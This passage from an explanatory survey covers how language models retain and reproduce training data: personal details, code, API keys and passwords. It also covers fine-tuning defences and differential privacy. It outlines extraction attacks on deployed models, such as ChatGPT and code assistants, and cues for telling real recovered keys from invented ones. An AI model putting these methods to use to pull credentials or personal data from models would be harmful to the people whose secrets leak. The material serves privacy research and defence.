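|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-6.9B | mGPT3-13B | GPT-J-6B |
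| Training data tested | The Pile | mC4, 32 languages | Enron emails in the Pile |
| Email addresses reproduced | 19.6% | 1.08% | 0.95% |
| Phone numbers reproduced | 4.2% | 0.23% | – |

Language explains little of the variation in how often models reproduce email addresses. In the main test, mGPT3-13B reproduced 21 of 2,000 English addresses, almost the same rate as its average across all languages.

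The training corpus doesn't explain the difference by itself either. GPT-J was trained on the Pile and is nearly as large as Pythia-6.9B, yet it reproduced less than 1% of the Enron addresses. But the Enron emails are only one of the Pile's 22 parts, and other parts may contain addresses that are easier to reproduce.

Cues explain why Luo and colleagues don't treat their successes as retention, but not why they had so few. Cues could account for the difference only if the prompts in the Pile sample revealed much more of the answers. Someone could check this quickly by calculating the overlap for the 66 items that Pythia-6.9B reproduced.

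Duplication and the choice of denominator are the most likely explanation. Subramani and colleagues sampled from all the places where personal information appears, so an address that appears 1,000 times was 1,000 times as likely to be chosen as one that appears once. Models also reproduce these frequently repeated addresses most often. Makhlouf and colleagues recovered 2.1% of the different email addresses on their list. Sampling appearances at random instead would have raised that share to about 7%, even with every address in the top group counted as appearing only 50 times.

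Luo and colleagues selected passages that contained both an email address and a phone number, usually with exactly one name. This filter probably left out many heavily copied addresses, such as those in software licences. They also stopped each output after 15 tokens, which may have cut off some long addresses.

Chance isn't a plausible explanation. With 42 successes among 214 email addresses, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way.

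The two results are therefore compatible. The 13.6% figure is the chance that a model, given the preceding text, reproduces an item picked from the places where such information appears. The share of people whose details the model has retained could be much lower. Luo and colleagues show that many apparent leaks are inferences from the prompt, but their conclusion that leakage is rare applies best to details that appear only a few times. It doesn't cover the phone numbers that appear dozens of times in the Enron emails, about a quarter of which were produced by at least one model.

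### Near-copies and copied logic in code

Code raises the same problem, because programmers often write the same routine in nearly the same way. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of the open model OLMo 3 32B, one saved before a late stage of training and one saved after it. From the data for that stage, they chose Python functions with distinctive logic, such as hard-coded business rules. They gave both versions the code leading up to each function and the function's first line, which states its name and inputs.

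The later version produced near-copies of 1.6% of the functions, and the earlier version did so for 1.2%. Only 0.5% of the functions were nearly copied by the later version alone, so the earlier version had also produced near-copies of about 70% of the functions that the later one nearly copied. Without this comparison, an auditor would have attributed all of the later version's near-copies to the late training stage.

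The comparison can underestimate or overestimate retention. Cooper and colleagues argue that a model has effectively seen a passage if its training data contained a near-copy. The functions in this test are rewritten versions of public code, and the earlier model version may have trained on the originals, so some of the near-copies that both model versions produced may be retained from earlier training. The late stage also included much other code, so the later model version may produce more near-copies because it became better at programming.

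Meeus and colleagues also looked for what they call functional memorization, where a model reproduces a function's behaviour in different code. An AI coding agent wrote ten test inputs for each function, ran the original and the model's function on them, and compared the results. A function counted if at least 80% of the results matched, the text was not a near-copy, and the earlier version of the model failed the same test. In one case, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The later version of the model wrote a differently organised function that gave the same results on 80% of the inputs, while the earlier version's function matched on none.

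For OLMo 3 32B, between 1.0% and 3.4% of the functions met this definition, depending on the dataset and programming language. A text comparison would have missed 92% of the functions whose behaviour only the later version reproduced. Unlike a phone number, a medical note doesn't have to be exact to be useful, so if the hospital checked its model only for exact sentences from patients' notes, it could miss a diagnosis that the model repeats in other words.

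However, some functional memorization may be learned structure rather than retained content. Python functions that the later version reproduced only in behaviour had an average of 83 near-equivalents in the late-stage data, compared with 14 for functions that it reproduced in neither way. A routine with 83 near-equivalents isn't specific to one record, and a model could have learned it from any of them. The fixed values for particular cities are closer to content if they appear in only one company's code. A test that changed only those values would show more clearly whether the model had learned structure or content.

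## Credentials and personal data recovered from deployed systems

Companies that run commercial language models rarely publish their training data, so outside researchers can't check a model's output against it. This is a particular problem for access keys, because a model that has learned only a key's format can invent convincing ones. Researchers have therefore developed other ways to tell real keys from invented ones. They have recovered real keys from commercial systems, including some recent models, but they can't tell what share of the keys in the training data those systems retain.

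### Checking a string without the training data

Access keys get into training data because programmers write them directly into code and then publish it. GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for leaks, counted 28.65 million new secrets of this kind on GitHub in 2025 (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026).

The usual check on a recovered string is to search for it in public code. A match is much stronger evidence of memorization for a key than for a phone number. The 2,074 real phone numbers that Luo and colleagues' model listed could have been lucky guesses, because a fair share of possible phone numbers are real. A Google API key has 35 characters after its fixed opening, each with 64 possible values, which gives up to 210 bits of entropy. Even if all 28.65 million leaked secrets were Google keys, a random string in the right format would have less than a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of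 matching one.

Researchers can also test a key by sending it to the service that issued it. If the service accepts the key, the key is real and still active. The test misses keys that their owners have cancelled, and researchers limit or avoid it because using a stranger's key may give access to that person's account.

### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

The first well-known extraction of training data from a large language model targeted OpenAI's GPT-2. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, generated text from the model, picked out passages it might have memorized, and reviewed them by hand. OpenAI had not released the training set, but Neel and Chang (2023), in *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models*, point out that it came from public data, which made it possible to verify the results.

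A baseline method that ranked the output by probability alone found only nine verified passages. The researchers found more by using other models, such as smaller versions of GPT-2, as references. In total, they identified about 600 memorized passages.

ChatGPT was a harder target because OpenAI had post-trained it to behave as an assistant. Nasr and colleagues still got it to output passages from its training data (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, 2023). *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), which summarizes the work, describes it as the first large-scale extraction from an aligned model in a production system. Under the attack, ChatGPT output training data 150 times as often as in normal use. Post-training had therefore made the retained text less likely to appear without removing it from the weights, so a test that imitates ordinary users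 can greatly underestimate retention.

### Code-completion tools

Code-completion tools suggest the next piece of a program as a programmer types. In *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether such tools would fill in hard-coded credentials, which are passwords and keys written directly into code. They tried 18 types of credential on two commercial tools, two open models and two chatbots.

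They filtered the output in stages, keeping only strings that had the right format, looked random, and contained no obvious patterns or words such as "EXAMPLE". They then searched GitHub for each remaining string.

| System | Suggestions | Passed the format checks | Found in public code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 8,127 | 2,702 | 200 |
| Amazon CodeWhisperer | 736 | 129 | 18 |
| Code Llama | 194 | 100 | 24 |
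| Stable Code | 70 | 52 | 11 |
| Gemini | 551 | 445 | 8 |
| ChatGPT | 353 | 96 | 4 |

Copilot's total is high partly because it offers up to ten suggestions at a time. The last two columns are more informative. Depending on the system, 76% to 98% of the strings that passed the format checks did not appear in public code. Gemini had the highest share of well-formed strings and the lowest share of matches, as one would expect of a model that has learned the structure of keys but retained few of them. However, the researchers had told the chatbots what format to use, so Gemini did not have to supply all of that structure itself.

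In 103 of Copilot's 200 matches, the string was the credential originally in the file being completed. The other 97 were credentials from elsewhere in public code, so a programmer who asks for a placeholder could receive someone else's key.

A match in public code doesn't always mean that a secret has leaked. Huang and colleagues tested some keys directly, but only types that developers use to try out payment services without real money. Two worked, and both were samples from the documentation of Stripe, a payment company. Five of the six systems produced one, and four produced the other. Reproducing a sample key like this exposes nobody, and because many programs share it, it is closer to structure than to content.

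Copilot has an optional filter that blocks suggestions matching public code. With the filter on, the number of well-formed strings fell from 2,702 to 1,396, and the share found in public code fell from about 7% to 5%. That implies about 70 matches instead of 200, which suggests a larger effect than the slight reduction in memorized secrets that the researchers reported. The filter still let many matches through, and it changed only what users saw, not what the model had retained. CodeWhisperer's similar filter made almost no difference.

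### Keys recovered from three recent models

In September 2026, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues reported in *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs* that they had recovered keys from three newer models. They had access only to the models' output text, not the probabilities behind it.

| Model | DeepSeek keys | Google keys |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-27B | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-Codex 5.3 | 1 | 0 |

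The researchers found all six of these keys in public code on GitHub. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, issued five of them. More than 113,000 DeepSeek keys leaked in public code in 2025, according to Security Ledger (2026), a security news site.

The result is good evidence that recent models still reproduce keys from public code, but it doesn't show how often. Zhao and colleagues present the six keys as representative examples and don't report how many attempts they made or how many wrong answers the models gave, so the table can't show that Qwen3-27B retains more keys than GPT-Codex 5.3. For ethical reasons, they didn't test the keys with the services that issue them, so some may be inactive, or may have the right format but never have been issued.

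The method also makes it uncertain which model a key came from, because it trains a smaller open model on the commercial model's answers and then uses the smaller model to generate more candidates. The keys in the study's controlled tests were private, so the smaller model could not have seen them before, but it may have retained some public keys from its own earlier training. The paper attributes all six keys to the commercial models. Testing the smaller model before training it on their answers would help to confirm this.

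The controlled tests also show why a correct format is weak evidence that a key is real. The researchers trained open models on 500 real keys of their own, so they knew every correct answer. In one set of tests, about 24% of the candidate Google keys that passed the researchers' checks were real, compared with only about 2% of the OpenAI keys.

### Token probabilities of real and invented keys

Researchers who can see a model's probabilities have another way to separate retained keys from invented ones. Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*, collected 311 real and 311 invented keys from the open code model StarCoder2-15B. They counted a key as real if the service accepted it or it appeared in public code as more than a usage example. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to each token.

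| | Real keys | Invented keys |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the tenth token (Google keys) | Over 0.9 | Often anywhere from 0 to 0.9 |
| Lead over the next most likely token | Usually large | Usually smaller |
| Typical token | Several characters | Often a single character |
| Repeated characters | Few | Common |

The model's confidence in a real key is low for roughly the first five tokens, then rises quickly and stays high. Nie and colleagues suggest that the model is uncertain until the tokens it has written match a sequence it has memorized. Some uncertainty at the start is unavoidable if a model has retained many keys. If it has retained 10,000 Google keys and the surrounding code doesn't indicate which one comes next, choosing among them takes 13.3 bits, even though the model could complete any of them.

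An invented key has no such turning point, because the format alone leaves many possible characters at each position. The researchers made the model choose the most probable string overall, and without a particular key to follow, this kind of search often repeats the same characters. One invented Google key, for example, continued "2-2-2-2". Real keys rarely contain such repetition. Zhao and colleagues examined 100 real keys from each of five providers, and for four of the providers, no key contained the same four-character sequence twice.

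The difference between retaining a key and knowing only its format can be measured in bits. Suppose a model writes a retained Google key in 20 tokens, giving each of the first five a probability of 1/10 and each of the other 15 a probability of 0.95. Encoding the key with these probabilities takes about 18 bits, nearly all of them for the first five tokens. A model that had learned only the format would need 210 bits, so this model holds about 192 bits of information about the key. The same model can know the format well enough to invent keys and also retain some real ones.

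However, a model's confidence doesn't show that a key is secret. Nie and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognize tokens from real keys, and it classified 71% to 96% of tokens correctly, depending on the model. For DeepSeek-Coder, fewer than half of the tokens it labelled as real came from real keys. The model had memorized an official sample key that ends in "EXAMPLE" and reproduced it as confidently as a real one. Some of the keys labelled as invented may have been real keys that their owners had cancelled and deleted from GitHub.

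### Predictable passwords

The strings that models invent are also much less random than they look. *Vibe Password Generation*, a study by the AI security company Irregular, asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations. The model produced only 30 different passwords, and one came up 18 times. All 50 contained L, 9, m, 2, $ and #, while most letters of the alphabet never appeared.

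A random 16-character password of this type would have about 98 bits of entropy, a measure of how hard it is to guess. Irregular estimated that Claude's passwords had about 27 bits, based on the frequency of characters at each position. The true figure is lower, because this estimate treats the positions as independent. Someone who tried the most common password first would have been right 36% of the time.

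Other models also generated predictable passwords. A 20-character password from GPT-5.2 had about 20 bits of entropy instead of the more than 120 expected of a random one. GitGuardian later collected 8,000 passwords from 40 models and found that all of them deviated strongly from random passwords. The GPT-5 models never repeated a whole password, but their passwords shared patterns.

The models have learned that strong passwords mix letters, digits and symbols, but they don't choose the characters evenly. A perfect structure-only model would give every random password of the same type the same probability. These tests measure what models write when someone asks for a password, which may differ from how well they predict passwords in existing text. They do show that a model can give high probability to characters in a string it has invented, since GPT-5.2 gave one character of its password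 a probability of 99.7%. Repeated characters aren't a reliable sign that a password was invented, because none of Claude's 50 passwords used the same character twice.

The public-code check is also less reliable because models invent predictable passwords. Developers sometimes publish a password that a model made up, and another researcher may later get the same password from the same model and find it on GitHub. GitGuardian classified 28,000 of 34 million passwords published on GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026 as model-generated. That is less than 0.1%, but these are the ones that models are likely to produce again. The problem is smaller for access keys, which providers normally generate at random. Researchers could reduce it further by checking that the string was published before the model was trained.

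### Missing rates and failed searches

None of these studies could measure what share of the keys in a commercial model's training data the model retained, because that would require a list of those keys. Copilot's 7% is instead the share of its well-formed suggestions that appeared in public code. When the training data are public, researchers can calculate how often a model discloses them, as Rabin, McGregor and Judd (2025) did for OLMo in *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation*.

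A key may be real even if a search doesn't find it. Huang and colleagues note that GitHub's search covers only the main version of each project, so it misses older versions, where a deleted key may remain. It also can't find keys that were never public. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found real API secrets in 111 conversations between users and chatbots, and some of the keys were still in use. If a company trained a model on such conversations and the model reproduced one of these keys, a search of public code would not find it. The check is therefore less reliable for keys that are still secret than for those already exposed.

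Extraction tests can also miss keys that a model has retained. Nie and colleagues had five open models complete 1,200 code files using each of two methods. A standard search for the most probable string recovered 845 real keys, while a method guided by the differences between real and invented tokens recovered 1,076.

A company that holds the training data doesn't depend on public searches, because it can test the model on every key in the data.

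## Fine-tuning on sensitive records

A hospital that wants a model trained on its own notes would usually fine-tune a general model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. A small dataset makes retention more likely because the model often sees each record several times and has fewer other records to learn the structure from. Experiments on such datasets show which training choices increase retention and how much of it a developer can prevent.

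### Two models trained on two halves of the data

The most detailed of these studies is *TRAP*. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues split a dataset at random into two halves and train one model on each, using the same procedure. To test whether a model retained a record, they compare the model that trained on the record, called the target, with the other model, called the reference. For each token, the score is

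advantage = log P_target(token | earlier tokens) − log P_reference(token | earlier tokens)

They average this score over the tokens of the secret.

Suppose Anna's directory entry is in the target's half. Both halves contain many of the company's numbers, so both models learn the format, the shared prefix and her department's pattern. Their effects on the score therefore cancel out. If the target assigns her number a probability of 1/2, as before, the total advantage is the 9 bits it retained about her.

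Averaged over many random splits, this score equals counterfactual memorization. A single pair of models gives a noisy estimate, because the result depends on how the data was split and on random variation in training. The method also requires each person's information to appear in only one half of the data. Otherwise both models may retain Anna's number, and the advantage would be close to zero.

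### Essays, applicant files and clinical cases

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues built three testbeds:

| Testbed | Training data | Secret | Prompt used to test retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | Real essays in which invented details replace the originals | Names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar details | The preceding text, starting after any earlier mention of the same detail |
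| Applicant files | Invented hiring paperwork | Email address, phone number and postal address | The applicant's name and application number, without the file |
| Clinical cases | Published case reports, each with an invented patient identifier | The diagnosis | The identifier, without the case report |

The clinical cases make it especially easy to distinguish learning structure from retaining content. A model that has learned some medicine can work out the diagnosis when the case report is in the prompt. If the prompt contains only an identifier such as "ZYRA-4927", the model can reliably give the right diagnosis only if it has retained that patient's record.

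The researchers then measured how well the secrets from the training data could be told apart from similar secrets that the model had never seen. They rescaled the AUC so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect separation:

retention score = 2 × |AUC − 0.5|

They calculated this score with several measures, including exposure and the half-split advantage. Most of the models were Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, so some of the results may not hold for larger models.

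### Training length, dataset size and learning rate

Developers normally hold back some records as a validation set, measure the model's error on them during training, and keep the version with the lowest error. This practice, known as early stopping, prevented much of the retention. When Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained past the lowest validation error, retention kept rising until about ten times as many passes through the data, then levelled off. In one set of experiments on the applicant files, they compared the two stopping points across 35 combinations of dataset size and task difficulty:

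| Average result | Lowest validation error | Longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a training secret, relative to an unseen one | 2.6 times | 112 times |
| Advantage over the reference, per token | 1.2 bits | 5.8 bits |
| Secret ranked first among the alternatives | 8% | 27% |

Models trained on smaller datasets retained more of each record. After the longer training, secrets from a set of 20 applicants were about 5,500 times as probable as unseen ones, compared with 2.7 times for a set of 2,198. Extra passes over the data don't explain most of this difference. On the essays and applicant files, the models trained on smaller datasets did not generally need more passes to reach their lowest validation error.

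A higher learning rate, which makes each update change the weights more, also increased retention, even among models that fitted their training data equally well. The researchers could not explain why. When they updated the model after every clinical case instead of after each batch of 16, a single pass produced as much retention as 70 batched passes at the same learning rate, so training on each record only once is not necessarily safe.

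Model size had no consistent effect on retention under early stopping. On the essays, the largest model retained the most when all the models used the same learning rate, but it retained less than the smallest when the researchers lowered the largest model's learning rate. A claim about how model size affects retention is therefore incomplete without the learning rate and the stopping point.

### Rules that a model can or can't learn

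In another version of the applicant files, the model had to produce a portal number, which a hidden rule computed from six details in the file. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues wrote five rules of increasing difficulty and kept the files otherwise identical. The easiest rule looks up a code in a short table. The hardest takes a weighted sum of details and keeps only its last four digits, so similar applicants get unrelated numbers.

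The models learned only the easiest of the five rules. With that rule, they could compute the portal numbers from the files, so memorizing the numbers would have done little to reduce training error, and with early stopping the models retained almost none. For the other four rules, they could reduce their training error only by linking each number to a particular applicant. After long training on one of these harder rules, the two larger models reproduced 15% to 20% of the portal numbers from the name and application number alone, while the reference models reproduced none.

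Whether digits are structure or content therefore depends on whether the model can learn the rule that produces them. These models failed to learn even a rule that adds a fixed amount to each digit, though a more capable model might have learned it. A developer can sometimes reduce retention by making the structure easier to learn, for example by including the fields that determine a value.

### Retained secrets behind a healthy validation curve

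Early stopping works worst for rare secrets in data that is otherwise easy to learn. The researchers included 20 unlearnable examples in a training set of 2,000. Each asked for an applicant's "favourite number", a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the file. When they trained on the 20 examples alone, validation error was lowest after one pass, because there was no rule to learn. When they trained on the full set, the smaller model's validation error kept falling for about ten passes because of the other 1,980 examples, and the model saw the 20 secrets again on each pass.

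A validation curve can fail to show this for two reasons. First, the validation set contains other people's records, so a model that retains Anna's number may predict them just as well as before. Second, the curve shows an average, which can fall even when the error on some examples rises. Suppose another pass lowers the error on ordinary validation examples by 0.1 bits, but raises it by 5 bits on questions about new random numbers because the model has become confidently wrong. If these questions make up 1% of the validation set, the average still falls by about 0.05 bits, so training continues.

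At the chosen stopping point, the 70-million-parameter model assigned the secrets a relative probability 66 times higher when trained on the mixture than when trained on the secrets alone. The factor was 15 for the 160-million-parameter model. However, a similar experiment that hid clinical cases among other records found no such effect in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. These models learned the easy examples in one or two passes, so early stopping ended training before the rare ones had been repeated many times.

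The essays have a milder form of the same problem. A phone number is a small, unpredictable part of an essay that is mostly ordinary English, and the English determines when training stops. Retention of the personal details in the essays rose from the start of training, whereas retention on the applicant files, where the secrets were the whole answer, stayed flat until validation error reached its lowest point.

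### A penalty on the advantage

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also use the half-split comparison to prevent retention. They first train the reference on one half of the data and freeze it. They then train the target on the other half, with this loss for each token:

loss = −log P_target + w × max(0, log P_target − log P_reference − ε)

The first term is the ordinary training error. The second is a penalty that applies only when the target's advantage over the reference exceeds a threshold, ε. The weight w sets the strength of the penalty.

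Suppose the reference gives the first digit of Anna's ending a probability of 1/10, and the threshold is zero. Ordinary training raises the target's probability for that digit. Once it passes 1/10, the penalty begins to apply, and its effect depends on w:

- If w is below 1, the probability keeps rising, but each update has less effect.
- If w is exactly 1, the two terms cancel, and this token stops affecting the weights.
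- If w is above 1, training pushes the probability back down towards 1/10.

But both models have learned where the hyphen in her number goes, so the target has little advantage in predicting it and trains on it normally. The method therefore doesn't need anyone to label the secrets.

If every token of a secret stays within the threshold ε, measured in natural logarithms, the target can give the whole secret of L tokens at most e^(Lε) times the probability that the reference gives it. For four digits and a threshold of 0.05, that is 1.22 times. But if the reference has itself retained Anna's number, the penalty will allow the target to retain it too.

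The choice of reference model matters here for the same reason as in measurement. When the researchers used the model from before fine-tuning as the reference, the penalty applied to everything the task taught. The target model got worse at the task and still retained almost as much content.

### Comparison with adapters, Goldfish loss and private training

The researchers compared the penalty with several other methods. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones, which limits how much a model can store. Goldfish loss excludes a pseudorandom selection of tokens from the training loss, so the model doesn't learn a passage as one unbroken string. Private training applies differential privacy by limiting each example's effect and adding noise.

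The table gives the error on new records, followed by the highest retention score from any measure. Lower is better for both. Each entry comes from one of the settings with the best trade-offs for that method, and errors are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Essays, 70 million parameters | Clinical cases, 1 billion | Rare numbers, 160 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish loss | 3.59 / 0.52 | 2.34 / 0.69 | 0.025 / 0.72 |
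| Low-rank adapter | 3.36 / 0.21 | 3.11 / 0.24 | 0.010 / 0.17 |
| Private training | 3.73 / 0.17 | 3.93 / 0.18 | 0.050 / 0.14 |
| Penalty | 3.52 / 0.16 | 2.92 / 0.24 | 0.015 / 0.08 |
| Penalty with adapter | 3.37 / 0.17 | – | 0.008 / 0.14 |

All of these models also used early stopping. With early stopping alone, the essay model's retention score was 0.71, and the model trained on the rare numbers retained them almost perfectly. The errors were 2.28 on the clinical cases and 0.012 on the rare numbers.

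Goldfish loss reduced retention only slightly on the clinical cases, partly because the secrets were short. If training leaves out one digit of a four-digit number, the model can still retain the other three, which hold 10 of the number's 13.3 bits. Leaving out tokens should work better at preventing the model from reciting long passages, because it can make a mistake at each omitted token.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that their penalty gives a better trade-off than any alternative, but low-rank adapters come close on two of the three tests. On the essays, an adapter alone had a clearly lower error than the penalty alone and only a slightly higher retention score. On the rare numbers, both methods scored within the range expected by chance, and the adapter had the lower error. The penalty has a clearer advantage on the clinical cases, especially with Llama 3.1 8B. In that test,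 a repeated version of the penalty scored 0.17 with an error of 2.06, while an adapter scored 0.20 with an error of 2.91, but each setting had one training run.

A hospital could reasonably start with early stopping and an adapter, since both are simple, and add the penalty if its tests still find retained records. The penalty requires a second model, and the final model learns from only half the records.

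The evidence for the penalty also has other limits:

- **No formal guarantee.** Unlike differential privacy, the penalty limits the target only relative to one reference, and only where the advantage actually stays below the threshold.
- **No adaptive attacker.** The tests don't include an attacker who knows about the defence and trains similar models to calibrate an attack. The strongest penalties made training secrets less probable than unseen ones, and an attacker could use that difference to identify them.
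- **Few secrets.** The comparisons on clinical cases and rare numbers used only 20 secrets each. Chance alone can produce scores of up to about 0.26, so these tests can't rank methods that score below that.

### Excluding part of the text from the training loss

Fine-tuning data often pair an input with an answer, such as a patient's notes with a discharge letter. Many developers use loss masking, which excludes the input from the training loss, so the model reads the input but trains only to predict the answer. This removes the direct pressure to predict secrets in the input, but the model still trains to predict any secrets in the answer.

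Whether the model retains a secret in the answer depends heavily on what the input shows. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, put a random code in the answer of each canary example and either showed the code in the input or blanked it out there. They then hid the code in the input and measured the exposure of the original:

| Input during training | GPT-OSS-20B, bank queries | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, screenshots |
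|---|---|---|
| Code visible | Below 1.2 bits after 64 appearances | 1.4 bits after 128 appearances |
| Code blanked out | 13.3 bits, the maximum, by 16 appearances | 14.3 bits, the maximum, by 4 appearances |

Random guessing gives a median exposure of 1 bit, so the models retained almost nothing about the visible codes despite producing them dozens of times in training. They had learned to copy the codes from the input. When the researchers put a different code there, GPT-OSS-20B gave the new code every time and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so 91% of the time. When the code was blanked out, the models could not copy it and could reduce their training error only by linking it to the rest of the record.

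Between these extremes, as with the portal numbers, the models retained more when the rule for working out the code was harder to learn. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on screenshots that showed each code scrambled. After four appearances, median exposure was less than 2 bits when blocks of characters were reversed, 3.1 bits when every character was shifted by four places, and 8.8 bits when the shift was combined with the longest reversal.

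However, models can retain a secret even when it is visible in the input. When Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained models on the applicant files past the lowest validation error, the models began to retain email addresses and phone numbers, although these were in the input and only the answer counted towards the loss. Their models were much smaller and may have been worse at copying. Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that a model that hasn't learned to copy might retain even visible secrets.

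Many sensitive details appear only in the input. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, using records from a Munich hospital. They gave Llama 3.2 1B the text before a patient's or doctor's name, plus the name's first letter. The model completed 25 names correctly before fine-tuning and an average of 46 across five fine-tuned versions, but the number of different names barely changed, from 15 to 14. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the number of correct completions fell from 83 to 48.

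These figures are weak evidence of retention. The original models had never trained on the hospital's private records, so their correct answers must have come from common names or clues in the text. The comparison also does not separate retention from learning how hospital letters are written. A model fine-tuned on similar letters about other patients would be a better baseline.

### Changing the records before training

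A developer can also remove secrets from the data, but each way of doing so has a different effect on the structure:

| Change | Structure that remains | Content that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicate documents | Nearly all of it, although common values become less frequent | Secrets that appear once, or in several different documents |
| Replacing details with placeholders | Where each kind of detail belongs | Details that the software missed |
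| Replacing details with invented values | Formats, plus common values and links between fields if the generator reproduces them | Details that the software missed |

Removing duplicates helps because repetition strongly increases retention, but a model can retain text after a single appearance. In one of Schwarzschild and colleagues' tests, canaries that Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained on only once had a median exposure of 4.1 bits. Removing duplicate documents also won't remove Anna's number if it appears in the signature of a hundred different emails, so a developer has to look for repeated values as well as repeated documents.

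Placeholders remove a detail completely if they replace every copy. A model trained on "Call [PHONE]" learns that a phone number belongs there, but not what one looks like. It may also learn to write placeholders. When Szep and colleagues masked the personal details in the answers for one task, the number of placeholders in the model's output rose from 1,788 to 4,507. Placeholders in the output are useful if staff will fill in the details later, but not if a hospital needs realistic sample letters.

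Replacing a sensitive detail in only some places can be worse than not replacing it at all. If software blanks out a phone number in the patient's notes but misses it in the discharge letter that the model must write, the model can't copy the number and has to learn it from the rest of the record. Schwarzschild and colleagues found the most retention under this condition. A hospital should check the text the model is trained to write especially carefully, and replace each detail in both the input and that text.

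Szep and colleagues also used placeholders after fine-tuning, training models to prefer the masked version of a passage to the original. This reduced the number of names that the 8-billion-parameter Llama model completed correctly from 48 to 3. But the penalized passages expose the model to real names, and the method may teach the model not to output names it still retains.

Invented values preserve more of the structure. In the student essays, each real detail was replaced with an invented one of the same type. A model can learn the format of a phone number from invented numbers, and any that it retains reveal nothing about the original owners. Invented values also make any real details that the software missed harder to recognize as real.

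The model can learn the deeper layers of structure only if the replacement software reproduces them. If the software replaces Anna's name and email address independently, the model can no longer learn that the company forms addresses from names. It can still learn this if the software invents a name and derives the address from it. The same applies to the hospital's clinical details, since replacing every patient's age at random would hide the link between age and disease.

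### How other training data affect a secret

Retention depends on what else the model trains on, even when the record and the number of copies stay the same. Research from 2024 found that earlier exposure to a pattern can make later secrets that fit the pattern easier to retain. Learning structure can therefore increase retention, although it can also reduce the need for it.

Schwarzschild and colleagues found a related effect with random codes. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a fixed set of canaries, then repeated the training with extra canaries that appeared 8 or 16 times. Median exposure rose from 4.1 to 7.0 bits for canaries that appeared once, and from 10.0 to the maximum of 14.3 bits for those that appeared twice. The extra codes contained no information about the original ones, so the model could not have used them to guess the originals better. The extra canaries may instead have taught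 the model to connect a code to the rest of its record, much as training on some people's biographies can help a model learn facts about others.

Later training can also bring out personal data that a model didn't previously output. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, call this assisted memorization. They inserted email addresses from the Enron corpus into Wikipedia text, each once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL and other models on the result. They saved a copy of the model after each tenth of the training and gave each copy 25,000 short prompts from the web. Some addresses did not appear in the output soon after the model trained on them, but appeared after it trained on other text. In some settings, these made up to a third of the memorized addresses.

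To find out whether the delay was inevitable, the researchers repeated the later stage of training with different data. The four addresses they tested became extractable in only about 36% of the attempts, so the particular text mattered. When they removed later text containing names that matched those in the addresses, all but 10 of the 177 addresses that had appeared late stopped appearing.

This shows that overlapping text triggers the output, but not that the model had retained the whole address from its single appearance. After seeing more of the same names, the model could have built some addresses from the usual naming pattern. A comparison with real addresses left out of the training data, like the one Luo and colleagues made, would help show whether it did.

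The same uncertainty affects their finding that adding addresses puts existing ones at risk. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on the full set of addresses instead of a tenth of it, the number they could extract from the original tenth rose more than sevenfold. The extra addresses may have made the model retain more, made it more likely to write addresses at all, or taught it the naming pattern better. Each of these increases the risk that an owner's address will be disclosed.

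Removing some records can also cause a model to reveal others. After Borkar and colleagues deleted the addresses they had extracted and fine-tuned the original model again, the new model produced some addresses that the earlier one had not. The earlier model had already given these addresses unusually high probabilities, so they had probably been close to appearing. If the hospital deletes one patient's notes and retrains, it should test the new model on the remaining patients.

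Exposure also depends on when a secret appears in fine-tuning, but the effect varies with the learning-rate schedule. Schwarzschild and colleagues placed eight copies of each canary early, in the middle or late in GPT-OSS-20B's fine-tuning. With a constant learning rate, median exposure was 3.7 bits for early canaries and 13.3 for late ones. With a rate that fell during training, the order reversed, with 8.8 bits for early canaries and 1.3 for late ones. A hospital therefore can't rely on training on sensitive notes first and public text afterwards as a defence unless it has tested this with its own learning-rate schedule.

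A test of the hospital's model applies only to the version tested. If another department later fine-tunes the model on appointment letters that mention some of the same patients, that department should test the new version on the original clinical notes as well as on the letters.

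## Training with differential privacy

The hospital can test its fine-tuned model, but a test covers only the records and prompts that someone tries. Differential privacy limits in advance how much any one record can affect the model, and the limit holds for every prompt. However, it makes models less accurate, and how well it protects people depends on what the developer counts as one record.

### What the guarantee limits

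Training involves chance, so training twice on the same data gives two different models. Differential privacy compares the probabilities of these models under two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one privacy unit. The unit might be one document or all of one patient's notes. A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set of possible models S,

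Pr[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S] + δ

S can be any set, such as all the models that complete Anna's phone number correctly, where D contains her directory entry and D′ doesn't. If ε and δ are both zero, the two probabilities are equal, so no record has any effect and the model learns nothing. Raising ε, often called the privacy budget, lets one record affect the model more. The δ term is a small allowance for cases that break the e^ε limit.

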